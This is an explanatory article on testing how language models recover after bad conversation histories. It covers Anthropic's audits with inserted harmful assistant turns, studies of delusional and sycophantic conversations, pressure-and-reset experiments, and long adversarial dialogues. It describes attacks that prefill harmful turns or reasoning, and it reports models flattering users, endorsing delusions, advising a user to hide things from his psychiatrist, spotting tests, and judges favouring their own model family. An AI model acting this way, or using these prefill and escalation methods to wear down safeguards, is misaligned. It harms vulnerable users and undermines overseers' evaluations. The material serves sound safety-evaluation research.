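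The low scores make it unlikely that the grader passed every sensible reply, including those that just continued a good conversation. Under that rule, Opus 4.5 would have scored at least 60% if 60% of the conversations were fine and it handled them normally.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to estimate how often Claude was sycophantic in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The rate was 9% overall, 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. If only 9% of the older conversations had needed correcting, even Opus 4.5 could not have reached its score without some credit for needless corrections. But the rate in the older set may well have been higher, since earlier models wrote the replies and the topics may have differed.

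Whether a conversation needs correcting also depends on where the tester cuts it. If the novelist's last request is for another word for "gloomy", some readers would want the model to revisit the earlier praise for her chapter, and others would find that strange. Anthropic could settle much of this by having people label whether each history needs a correction before testing any model on it, then publishing separate rates per model for the two groups.

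### The filtered test of 2026

In the April 2026 study, Anthropic selected user feedback conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, then had newer models continue them. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic trained on the same kind of material, also improved, and both models did better across the other topics too.

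The filter removes most of the denominator problem, because every history now contains something to correct. But Anthropic also changed the score, which is now the rate of sycophancy in the new reply. A model that explains manuscript formatting and ignores the earlier praise would pass, so we can't tell from the 2026 result whether Opus 4.7 would improve on the 10%.

Anthropic had trained Claude for this situation. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which the user didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. The company identified ways they did this, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial training conversations from those patterns. It says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this data, because many other things change between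 models.

One of its examples shows a correction that loses little warmth. A user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It used the history as evidence about the user rather than defending the earlier answers.

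### Delusional conversations continued by other models

Outside Anthropic, the closest match to these tests is a study by Nicholls and colleagues, who inserted a delusional conversation into the context of five models. One of the researchers had created the conversation by chatting with OpenAI's GPT-5.0 Instant as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of the 116 turns, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

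The team then sent each model one of 16 messages from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication or to cut off his family. It used 12 of the messages at each of the study's three cut points. Human raters scored each reply without knowing which model had written it. They used a scale from 0 to 3 for each of four risky behaviors, including agreement with the delusion, and four protective ones, such as challenging the delusion or referring Lee to outside help.

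Opus 4.5 was among the safest models. Its average protective score rose from 1.96 with no history to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after the full conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant also became more protective once it had some history. The older GPT-4o's protective score fell from 0.71 to 0.15, and its risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12. The researchers collected a single reply for nearly every combination and used only one story, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two groups is large.

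So Opus 4.5 can change course in a long conversation that has gone badly wrong. Its 10% result makes more sense if most of Anthropic's histories contained only mild flattery or none. The danger is much clearer in Lee's messages than in a request for manuscript formatting, which gives no sign of an emergency.

A model can recognize the danger and still respond badly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in character, told Lee to keep the details from his psychiatrist, but when the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, it described its own failures accurately. *Lost in Delusion* similarly found that models detected simulated users' distress about equally well whether or not the users were delusional, but responded to it very differently in the two cases.

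The raters scored warmth separately from risk. After the full conversation, Opus 4.5 was the warmest model in the study, at 2.80 out of 3, and was still one of the safest. Moore and colleagues measured related behaviors on conversations selected for each one. The table gives the share of replies that showed each behavior.

| Who wrote the reply | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed platonic affection |
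|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 60.0% |
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 57.7% |

Across companies, the more affectionate models tend to endorse more delusions, as we would expect from a trade-off. This pattern disappears within the Claude models. Opus 4.7 expressed affection far more often than Haiku 4.5 but endorsed delusions at almost the same rate. It was also about as affectionate as GPT-4o but endorsed delusions a third as often. The trade-off that Anthropic describes may have been real for the way it trained its 4.5 models, but it seems avoidable.

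Moore and colleagues score a reply to every user message in a stretch, including the harmless ones, so these figures too should be compared with the chatbot's original rate rather than with 100%. In the stretches they selected because the chatbot dismissed evidence against the user's belief, it did so in only 22.4% of its original replies. GPT-4o did so in 5.7% of its replies on the same stretches, about a quarter of the original rate.

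### Correcting without driving the user away

A user who has confided in a warm chatbot for weeks may feel betrayed by a sudden correction. Nicholls and colleagues warn that if a model helps build a delusion and then abruptly reverses, it can seem to be gaslighting or abandoning the user, who might keep the belief and lose the only partner they had discussed it with. They recommend that the model acknowledge what happened, take responsibility and repair the relationship.

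With Lee, Opus 4.5 often interrupted the exchange, described his experiences as possible symptoms, and said that it was not conscious and not Anima. It admitted that it had helped build the story, then urged him to turn to other people while telling him "I'm not abandoning you". GPT-5.2 also apologized at times, but it sometimes recast the earlier claims as metaphor, and a user who had taken them literally might feel that it was denying what had been said. In its best reply, GPT-5.2 declined to write the letter Lee wanted explaining the simulation to his family, and instead drafted one in which he told them he was frightened and needed help.

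Warm replies also failed when they steered Lee away from one harmful act but left the belief behind it in place. In one reply, Opus 4.5 tried to stop him from recruiting followers but assured him that the awakening was real. In another, it directed him to outside help but called itself Anima again.

The researchers couldn't test whether a real user would accept these corrections, and they graded one reply at a time. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) argue for judging a model over the whole conversation, by when it recognizes the problem, whether it continues to recognize it, and how well it intervenes.

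Correcting too often also does harm. In *Lost in Delusion*, Haiku 4.5 stayed safe by giving more clinical replies, but it was more dismissive than GPT-5.5, which remained empathetic without going along with the delusion. Nicholls and colleagues point out that a user who feels dismissed may ignore a referral or move to a chatbot that agrees with them. In everyday conversations the harm is smaller but more frequent. A novelist whose chapter is good gains nothing when a model invents faults to appear independent, and she may stop trusting its criticism.

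Because most conversations don't need correcting, a model that objects needlessly in only a minority of them can still make more needless objections than useful ones. At Anthropic's rate of 9%, 90 of 1,000 guidance conversations would contain sycophancy. If a model corrected 90% of those and wrongly objected in 20% of the rest (both rates are invented), it would make 81 useful corrections and 182 needless objections, so more than two thirds of its objections would be mistakes. The same model would score 90% on a test set made up only of sycophantic histories.

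## Harmful turns inserted by an auditing model

Users supplied the conversations in the self-harm and sycophancy tests, so they cover only problems that users ran into and chose to share. To test how a model behaves after it has apparently helped with fraud or a weapons project, Anthropic has another model write the whole conversation, including the harmful replies. This test is part of Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, in which recent Claude models also scored well on sycophancy. Anthropic reports the result as "full-turn prefill susceptibility".

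### How the audit works

Each investigation begins with a seed instruction, which describes a scenario Anthropic wants to explore. Anthropic's researchers write most of these by hand. A model called the investigator, or the auditor in older reports, turns the instruction into a conversation with the tested model. According to the report on Claude Opus 4.6, the investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, rewind the conversation to try another approach, and insert assistant replies. A filter checks its work for needlessly unrealistic users and tools. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the tested model on dozens of qualities, including warmth and cooperation with misuse.

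In an invented example, the seed instruction is to test whether the model would help falsify a company's accounts. The investigator sets up a bookkeeping assistant and plays the office manager. It inserts two replies in which the assistant moves an invoice into an earlier quarter to make sales look better, then has the manager ask it to move a third. If the tested model complies, the judge should give it a high score for susceptibility (higher is worse). A refusal should score low, even if the model never mentions that the first two invoices are now false.

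The metric is therefore narrower than recovery. Anthropic defines it as concerning behavior after the auditor has added harmful turns in the tested model's voice, so the model only has to stop taking part, whereas the self-harm test requires it to change the course of the conversation. The score can also include misbehavior that would have occurred anyway, because the definition doesn't include a comparison with the same conversation without the added turns.

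### What goes into the score

For the Sonnet 4.6 report, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 conducted and scored the investigations. A helpful-only model lacks the training that makes ordinary Claude models refuse harmful requests, so it should be willing to write turns that they might decline. For each tested model, the auditing model ran about 820 seed instructions four times each, or about 3,280 investigations, most of which contained many separate conversations. It scored each investigation from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published the averages.

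The prefill score rests on fewer investigations than that. In the Sonnet 5 report, Anthropic explains that the judge gives this score only when the investigator used prefill, and the same presumably held for Sonnet 4.6. If the investigator did so in a share $u$ of $N$ investigations, and the scores have standard deviation $s$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$m = 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{uN}}$$

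Anthropic doesn't publish $u$. If it were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the Sonnet 4.6 score would be based on 328 investigations. Its margin of error would be about three times as wide as that of a metric with the same spread that the judge scored in every investigation. Repeated runs of the same seed instruction widen the margin further, as they do in the multi-turn tests.

An average also hides the difference between rare, severe failures and common, mild ones. A model that scores 9 in 5% of its investigations and 1 in the rest averages 1.4. So does a model that scores 2 in 40% of them and 1 in the rest, but a developer should worry far more about the first model. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and includes appendix charts showing how often each score occurred.

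The investigator also chooses when to insert a turn and what to put in it based on the model's replies, so two models that start from the same seed instruction may get different insertions. If it writes more harmful turns for models that are hard to push into harmful behavior, those models face a harder test. Anthropic could avoid this by saving the inserted histories from one round of audits and giving them unchanged to every model.

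### Results for successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes the prefill scores as charts and compares only some of the models in its text. The table lists those written comparisons and the models that ran each audit. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable class of model.

| Report | Investigations per model | Investigator | Judge | Full-turn prefill susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 2,400 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | Chart only |
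| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | About 3,280 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | Chart only |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | About 2,900 | Helpful-only Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview | Worse than Sonnet 4.6, but low in absolute terms |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | About 4,100 | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only version of it | Mythos 5 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

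By this metric, Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 at recovering from harmful turns, even though it improved in overall alignment, resistance to misuse and sycophancy. Sonnet 5 also became more likely to follow harmful system prompts, including ones that told it to deceive users. In both cases, someone else has written part of the context before the model replies, so one possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 follows its context more closely, whatever the context contains.

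Opus 5 was the least susceptible to inserted turns of the four models in the September comparison. Anthropic had also called it the company's most aligned model to date on the audit as a whole. A model can therefore both resist inserted turns and behave well in general, although Sonnet 5 did not do both.

Anthropic says that in some of the September investigations, the investigator also inserted text into Mythos 5.1's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Recovery is probably harder when the model appears to have reasoned its way to helping than when it only appears to have helped. The published score may therefore overstate how susceptible the model is in public use.

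The June and September comparisons can't be joined into one ranking because Anthropic changed the investigator, the judge and many of the scenarios between them. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 5 in June, and Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in September, but these results don't show how Sonnet 4.6 compares with Opus 5. Anthropic had already warned in June that the Sonnet 5 results couldn't be compared with its earlier results for Mythos 5 because the investigator was new.

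### Invented and real histories

An auditing model can produce conversations that testers would struggle to find in user feedback, such as ones about planning a coup or making a chemical weapon. It can also rerun a scenario with one detail changed and repeat the test on every new model. Because the test set doesn't need to include users' private crises, a company could publish the conversations in full.

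Harmful turns written by an auditing model can arrive abruptly, without the many small steps that make a harmful reply seem normal by the end of a long chat. Anthropic lists very long conversations among the audit's blind spots, because it may take many turns to talk a model into something. It also warns that simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would. A low susceptibility score is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave after taking over a conversation that has been getting worse for weeks.

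Anthropic has tried combining the two kinds of history. In the Sonnet 5 audit, 86 scenarios began with real sessions that an automated search had identified as good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. Others continued real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless. In September, Anthropic said that it starts investigations from real sessions sparingly, because this can tie the test too closely to one situation and one model's transcript is unlike what a newer model would write.

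For Sonnet 5, Anthropic measured how well the model could tell different kinds of audit from real use. It scored each transcript in two ways. One score came from probes, which look for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany being tested or monitored. For the other, Anthropic asked the model at the end of the transcript how likely it was that the whole thing had been a test. It then calculated

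$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{audit}} > S_{\text{real}})$$

which is the probability that a randomly chosen audit transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. At 0.5 the score can't separate the two kinds, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

The probes and the model's own ratings both worked best on wholly invented conversations with simulated tools. The probes couldn't distinguish audits based on real sessions from the sessions themselves, though the ratings did better. The ratings, but not the probes, failed to distinguish invented coding tasks in a working computer environment from real sessions.

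Anthropic attributes the disagreement to who wrote the transcripts. Real sessions written by other models looked more like tests than Sonnet 5's own sessions according to the probes, but less like tests according to the ratings. Using a real history therefore doesn't guarantee that the tested model will treat it as real. All the real transcripts in this comparison were coding sessions, so the result may not apply to a conversation with a distressed user.

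In about 6% of the audit transcripts, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. After an investigator inserted turns about a rogue AI, for example, the model reasoned that this was "obviously a scenario designed to test" whether it would continue to comply. If such suspicion makes a model behave better, its susceptibility score will be too low. Evidence from Opus 4.6 suggests that the effect is modest. Anthropic used tools that examine and alter the model's internal activity, and concluded that a much less suspicious Opus 4.6 would have behaved only slightly worse in the audit.

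### When Claude audits Claude

Claude models played both investigator and judge in all four audits in the table. If Claude models share a blind spot, the investigator may not probe it and the judge may not notice it, so the tested model gets a good score. A judge might also be lenient toward a model from its own family.

Anthropic tested whether judges were lenient toward Claude by giving them transcripts in which a weaker model sometimes did something unacceptable, such as expanding its own permissions. It told the judges that either Claude or another leading model had written the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably better scores when they were told the author was Claude. Opus 4.5, whose helpful-only version judged the Sonnet 4.6 audit, favored Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

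That is a small bias, but some average scores in these audits are close to the bottom of the scale. In Petri, for example, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.2 out of 10 for voicing suspicion of a test, where the minimum is 1. A bias of 0.2 would be as large as the gap between that score and the minimum. The bias should mostly cancel out when a judge compares two Claude models, but not when it compares a Claude model with another company's.

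The experiment varied only who the judge believed had written each transcript. Anthropic deliberately used transcripts that none of the judges had written, so the results don't show whether a judge recognizes Claude's style and favors it. The experiment also can't detect mistaken standards that the judge and the tested model share. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written a transcript. Mythos 5 judged that audit, so the finding matters mainly if Mythos 5.1 judges a later audit.

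Human readers can catch some of what a judge misses. In an exercise with models it had trained to misbehave, Anthropic needed human review as well as the scores to tell some dangerous models from merely erratic ones.

### Petri and other companies' models

Petri, the open-source version of the audit, reduces the problem of shared judgment by having three models from different providers score each transcript and publishing the average. The version in the Sonnet 4.6 report ran 362 investigations per model and had somewhat fewer features than the internal audit. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether Petri kept the ability to insert assistant turns, but testers can check the code and add this feature if it's missing.

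Sonnet 4.6 scored better on Petri's five main metrics than any other company's model then available through an API. But Anthropic designed the test and uses the results to guide broad decisions about training, though it doesn't train on the audit scenarios. This makes the lead weaker evidence than one on an outside group's test would be.

In 2025, Anthropic also ran its auditing agent on several OpenAI models, producing thousands of simulated conversations. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3, but not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage. Both exercises covered many kinds of scenario and didn't isolate the effect of inserted turns. The studies of delusional conversations by Moore and colleagues and by Nicholls and colleagues give more direct evidence of how other companies' models continue a bad history.

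### Who can run these tests

Outside testers can use only full-turn prefills on current Claude models, but Anthropic kept partial-turn prefills for its own auditor because they help a little to get models to describe themselves. From Opus 4.6 on, Anthropic told the auditor to use more full-turn prefills and fewer partial-turn ones. It also told the judge to ignore replies to partial-turn prefills under many of the criteria, since the public can no longer misuse them.

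Newer Claude models have another restriction. When Claude reasons before a reply, the API returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the application sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are the same as when the model produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the programmer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

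The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. With Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced it to prevent distillation, in which someone uses a model's output, especially its reasoning, to train another model without permission.

A plain-text history written by a tester has no thinking blocks, so by this description the API has nothing to check. The same should be true of an old chat log that contains only the visible messages. The restriction affects a tester who lets a new Claude model hold a conversation and then replaces one of its good replies with a bad one, because every later thinking block will fail the check. The tester can remove those blocks, but the context then contains the model's later replies without the reasoning behind them. Anyone publishing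 the result should disclose the removal, since it could affect whether the model recovers.

With Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. If a second laboratory tries to replicate a test by replaying the transcript from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without an error. The two laboratories would then be running different tests, possibly without realizing it.

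Reasoning can also disappear when a conversation moves between models. Claude Opus 5.5 can use thinking blocks from earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but not from Fable or Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The API drops any block that the new model can't read. A real application that switched models mid-conversation would lose the same reasoning, so the loss is realistic in a test of such a switch. Opus 5.5 also has no setting that turns reasoning off, so outsiders can compare how it recovers with more or less reasoning, but not with none.

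Outsiders also lack the helpful-only investigator and can't insert private reasoning, so they can't fully reproduce Anthropic's susceptibility scores. They could still build a similar test with complete turns and their own scenarios. Giving every model the same histories would make that test better than the audit for comparing models.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have none of these interface restrictions. The tester runs the model and controls all the text it receives, including unfinished replies and inserted reasoning. Attackers can use the same control over a model's earlier turns to weaken its safeguards. The downloaded copy stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test on an identical model years later. Results from open models may not carry over to Claude or GPT models, whose size and training differ, but they are the easiest for outsiders to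 verify.

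## How much of the failure comes from the history

A model may reply badly after an inserted history because of the history, or because the request was too hard for it anyway. A tester can find out which by sending the same request with and without the history and comparing the replies. Shnaidman (2026) did this in *Reset Is Not Recovery* with factual multiple-choice questions, which have clear right and wrong answers.

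### The same question with and without pressure

In the clean context, the model gets only the question and its answer options. In the pressure context, the user argues for one wrong answer in three messages, first saying that it might be right, then that he is pretty sure, and finally that it is definitely correct. The model answers again after each message. For example, when the question is whether toads are frogs, the user insists that they are different species, although toads are technically frogs. The user then withdraws the pressure, for instance by asking the model to ignore his earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge.

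The user's messages follow a template, but the tested model writes every reply in the history itself, so the experiment is a scripted multi-turn test rather than a prefill stress test. The same damage measure would work just as well on inserted replies.

For each question, Shnaidman read off the probability that the model gave to each option letter and rescaled the numbers so that the displayed options added up to 1. Let $w_i$ be the wrong answer that the user pushes on question $i$, and let $p_i^{\rho}(w_i)$ be its probability after an attempted repair $\rho$, such as an instruction to ignore the pressure. The main measure is

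$$\Delta_i^{\rho} = p_i^{\rho}(w_i) - p_i^{\text{clean}}(w_i)$$

The paper calls this the hysteresis gap, after the physics term for an effect that outlasts its cause. A gap of 0 means the answer the user pushed is no more attractive to the model than it was before the user mentioned it. The subtraction matters because some wrong answers are attractive even when no user has pushed them.

The experiment tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic fields. Across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the pushed answer had an average probability of 0.101 in the clean context and 0.404 after the user asked the model to ignore the pressure, a gap of 0.303. The table gives the probability of the pushed answer for four of the models.

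| Model | Benchmark | Clean | After the pressure | After the reset instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 |
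| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 0.087 | 0.239 | 0.096 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU-Pro | 0.078 | 0.675 | 0.352 |

Here too, a model that drifts far can still recover. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B gave way to the user almost completely and then came most of the way back, while Gemma-2-9B barely gave way. On MMLU-Pro, every model kept a sizeable gap. The average gap was 0.43, compared with 0.18 on TruthfulQA, perhaps because a model that is unsure of the right answer is less likely to return to it.

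### What an unpaired score mixes together

After the reset instruction, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 91.2% of the TruthfulQA questions and 91.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. Comparing these nearly equal failure rates with those in the clean context shows a large difference in how well the model recovers on the two benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the clean context, wrong after the reset | 41.6% | 21.6% |
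| Wrong in both | 49.6% | 69.8% |
| All wrong answers after the reset | 91.2% | 91.4% |

On MMLU-Pro, most of the wrong answers were to questions that this small model couldn't answer even in the clean context. The history made it miss $41.6/49.2 = 84.6\%$ of the TruthfulQA questions and 78.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions that it had answered correctly without it.

Even this split leaves out some of the history's effect. On MMLU-Pro, the model's first choice was the pushed answer on 80.9% of the questions, so on at least 59% it gave the pushed answer where it would have been wrong anyway. In most of those cases, the pressure presumably replaced one wrong answer with another, which affects the hysteresis gap but not accuracy.

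Anthropic's prefill scores have no such baseline, and one is harder to build for real conversations than for quiz questions, which make sense without their history. If the request is to keep someone company until he falls asleep, deleting the earlier messages also removes what makes it dangerous. The tester therefore has to change one part of the history and keep the rest.

*DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety advice in everyday conversations with images, includes an experiment of this kind on 60 cases. In one, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 meters of clearance. An earlier message gives the vehicle's height as 2.26 meters in one version and 2.00 meters in the other, while the images, the assistant's earlier replies and the final request stay the same. Each model answered both versions three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 classified the replies.

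| Model | Told the user to go ahead, risk present | Told the user to go ahead, risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |

Opus 5.5 looks clearly better than GPT-6 Sol on the dangerous cases alone, but it also withheld a go-ahead in about 27% of the matched safe versions, compared with 15% for GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5.5 graded all the replies, including its own, so these results call for some caution. The edit changes a fact that the user supplied, so the experiment measures whether a model uses the conversation history, not whether it can take back bad advice.

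Pairing can also reveal effects that reverse during a conversation, which a single average over the whole conversation would hide. *Lost in Delusion* matched each delusional conversation with one in which the user showed the same distress without the delusion. While the distress was mild, the delusion made the models more likely to intervene, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Once the user was at risk of harm, it made the smaller open models less likely to intervene.

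### Instructions and edits that help a model recover

Shnaidman compared several ways of undoing the pressure. Some add a message and keep the whole history. Others change what the model receives.

| Repair | What the model receives | Restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset instruction | The full history and a request to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| Retraction | The full history and the user's admission that he was wrong | 2 |
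| System prompt | The full history and a warning about unsupported user claims | 2 |
| Self-check | The full history and an instruction to verify the answer first | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A two-message summary that endorses no answer, then the question | 11 |
| Rebuilt task | The question and a note that excludes the user's claims | 12 |
| Truncation | The reset instruction and the question | 14 |
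| Deletion | The question alone | 14 |

The criteria for "restored" are strict. The gap must be within 0.025 of zero, accuracy can be at most one point below its clean level, and three other measures must stay close to their clean levels. Qwen2.5-14B doesn't meet these criteria on TruthfulQA, even though its accuracy after the reset was 73.8%, compared with 76.2% in the clean context. The low counts therefore mean that instructions rarely erased the effect of the pressure, though they often reduced it a great deal.

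In the published figures, only one combination also appears to meet the rule after a reset instruction, Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA, rather than two, though this difference doesn't change the pattern. The second may be Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, which misses in the other direction because it gave the pushed answer less probability than in the clean context.

Deletion was bound to succeed, because its prompt is word for word the clean one. Partial removal is more informative. In five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history. It fell to 0.408 when Shnaidman removed the most insistent of the three messages, to 0.278 when only the mildest remained, and to 0.001 when all three were gone. The mildest message, in which the user merely thinks the answer "might be" something else, was therefore enough to preserve 60% of the effect.

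Models recovered well with the whole history still in place when Shnaidman added trusted evidence to the reset instruction. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The evidence came from the benchmark's reference answers, so the models were nearly given the solution. The result still shows that a contaminated history doesn't prevent a model from using good information.

For a chatbot, deletion means starting a new chat, and a person in a crisis would lose the messages that reveal the danger. A summary looks more practical, but somebody has to write it and keep the right details. For the man who had found a helpline awkward, it would have to include his thoughts of dying and his plan to tell nobody, and mark the assistant's remark about helplines as a mistake. We can't tell from multiple-choice results how well that would work. Shnaidman also tried open-ended questions, where the results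 were weaker and varied more between models.

### The user's words and the assistant's

The gap fell to −0.007 when Shnaidman replaced the pressure with the same number of neutral messages, so length alone doesn't explain it. When the options were reshuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the text of the pushed answer more than half the time but chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, which means it wasn't simply repeating a letter.

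Part of the gap appears even without persuasion. A neutral remark that some people mention the wrong answer produced a gap of 0.165, more than half the gap after three rounds of insistence. When the remark also described the answer as unsupported or incorrect, the gap was 0.072.

In the pressure context, unlike in these remarks, the user insists and the model has usually given in and written down the wrong answer. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. This matters a good deal for prefill stress tests, because the assistant's replies are the part that the tester inserts.

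In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks such as programming problems and database queries, split into pieces over several messages. The tasks came from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of them. After each conversation, Li and colleagues replayed the user's messages unchanged but replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer.

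Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, it rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when the team repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, so the content of the earlier replies lowered the scores, not their length. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 48 tasks per model and found a more lopsided effect. In 34 pairings of a model and a task, the model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with them. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information when its earlier replies were included and to answer when they weren't.

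To find out which replies hurt performance, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. They neutralized one reply at a time and let the model continue. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result. On tasks scored only as solved or unsolved, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

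These percentages need a comparison, because the team selected conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits on each. If any arbitrary edit fixed a failed conversation 10% of the time, six attempts would fix $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$ of them. The 10% is hypothetical, and the real rate could easily be higher. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) started from conversations that had ended in an unsafe reply, deleted the 15% of the user's words that its method ranked as most responsible, and had the model reply again. The new reply was safe in 84.3% of cases, compared with 43 to 50% (depending on the judge) after a matched random deletion. More than half of the apparent repair therefore required no knowledge of what had gone wrong. Anyone who edits a harmful history to find the cause of a failure needs a control with a meaningless edit of the same size.

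The assistant's earlier replies probably don't explain all of the failure in delusional conversations either. Moore and colleagues fitted a statistical model that controlled for how often those replies had shown the behavior being measured. Another 100 messages of history was still associated with about 4 points more delusional behavior and 4 points less discouragement of harm. Unlike the edits, this is a correlation, but it suggests that cleaning up the assistant's replies would leave part of the problem in place.

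### Live conversations with a persistent user

All of these experiments fix the user's messages in advance or replay them. In a live conversation, the user reacts to the model's replies, and the model itself made every earlier mistake. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, ran live conversations of up to 101 turns, many more than most tests allow. Perez and colleagues used the same basic idea in 2022, when they had language models generate adversarial dialogues.

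Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models with two opening requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. They withheld the wording of the requests for safety reasons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4, an automatic classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

In the short version, both sides produced two alternatives at every turn, so one opening request grew into a tree of 2,048 conversations. Salmani and Lewis built ten trees for each model and request. A full tree of 101 turns would be too large to build, so in the long version they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each combination. They counted both speakers' turns after the opening request, so turn 11 is the model's sixth reply and turn 101 is its 51st. The table shows the share of safe replies.

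| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points over its first six replies and 18 points over the next 45. A test that stops after ten or twelve turns would catch most of the drop, although the rate kept falling long afterwards.

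After turn 30 or 40, the classifier rated about half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so the cause wasn't simply a more aggressive user. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, but they add that a message can look harmless to the classifier and still pursue the harmful aim. For example, "And what comes after that?" is innocent in most conversations. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with refusals, while keeping the user's messages unchanged, would test their explanation directly.

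With 2,500 conversations per combination, chance hardly affects the later figures. But they cover only two requests and give no information about any others. The first-reply figures are much less certain. Ten trees with two opening replies each make 20 replies, which is consistent with every figure in that column being a multiple of 5%. A model that answers safely only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving 20 safe replies out of 20.

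The design also can't be used to rank the models, and Salmani and Lewis don't try to. Each model argues with a copy of itself, so a more capable model also faces a more capable opponent. One classifier made all the judgments, and no human raters checked them.

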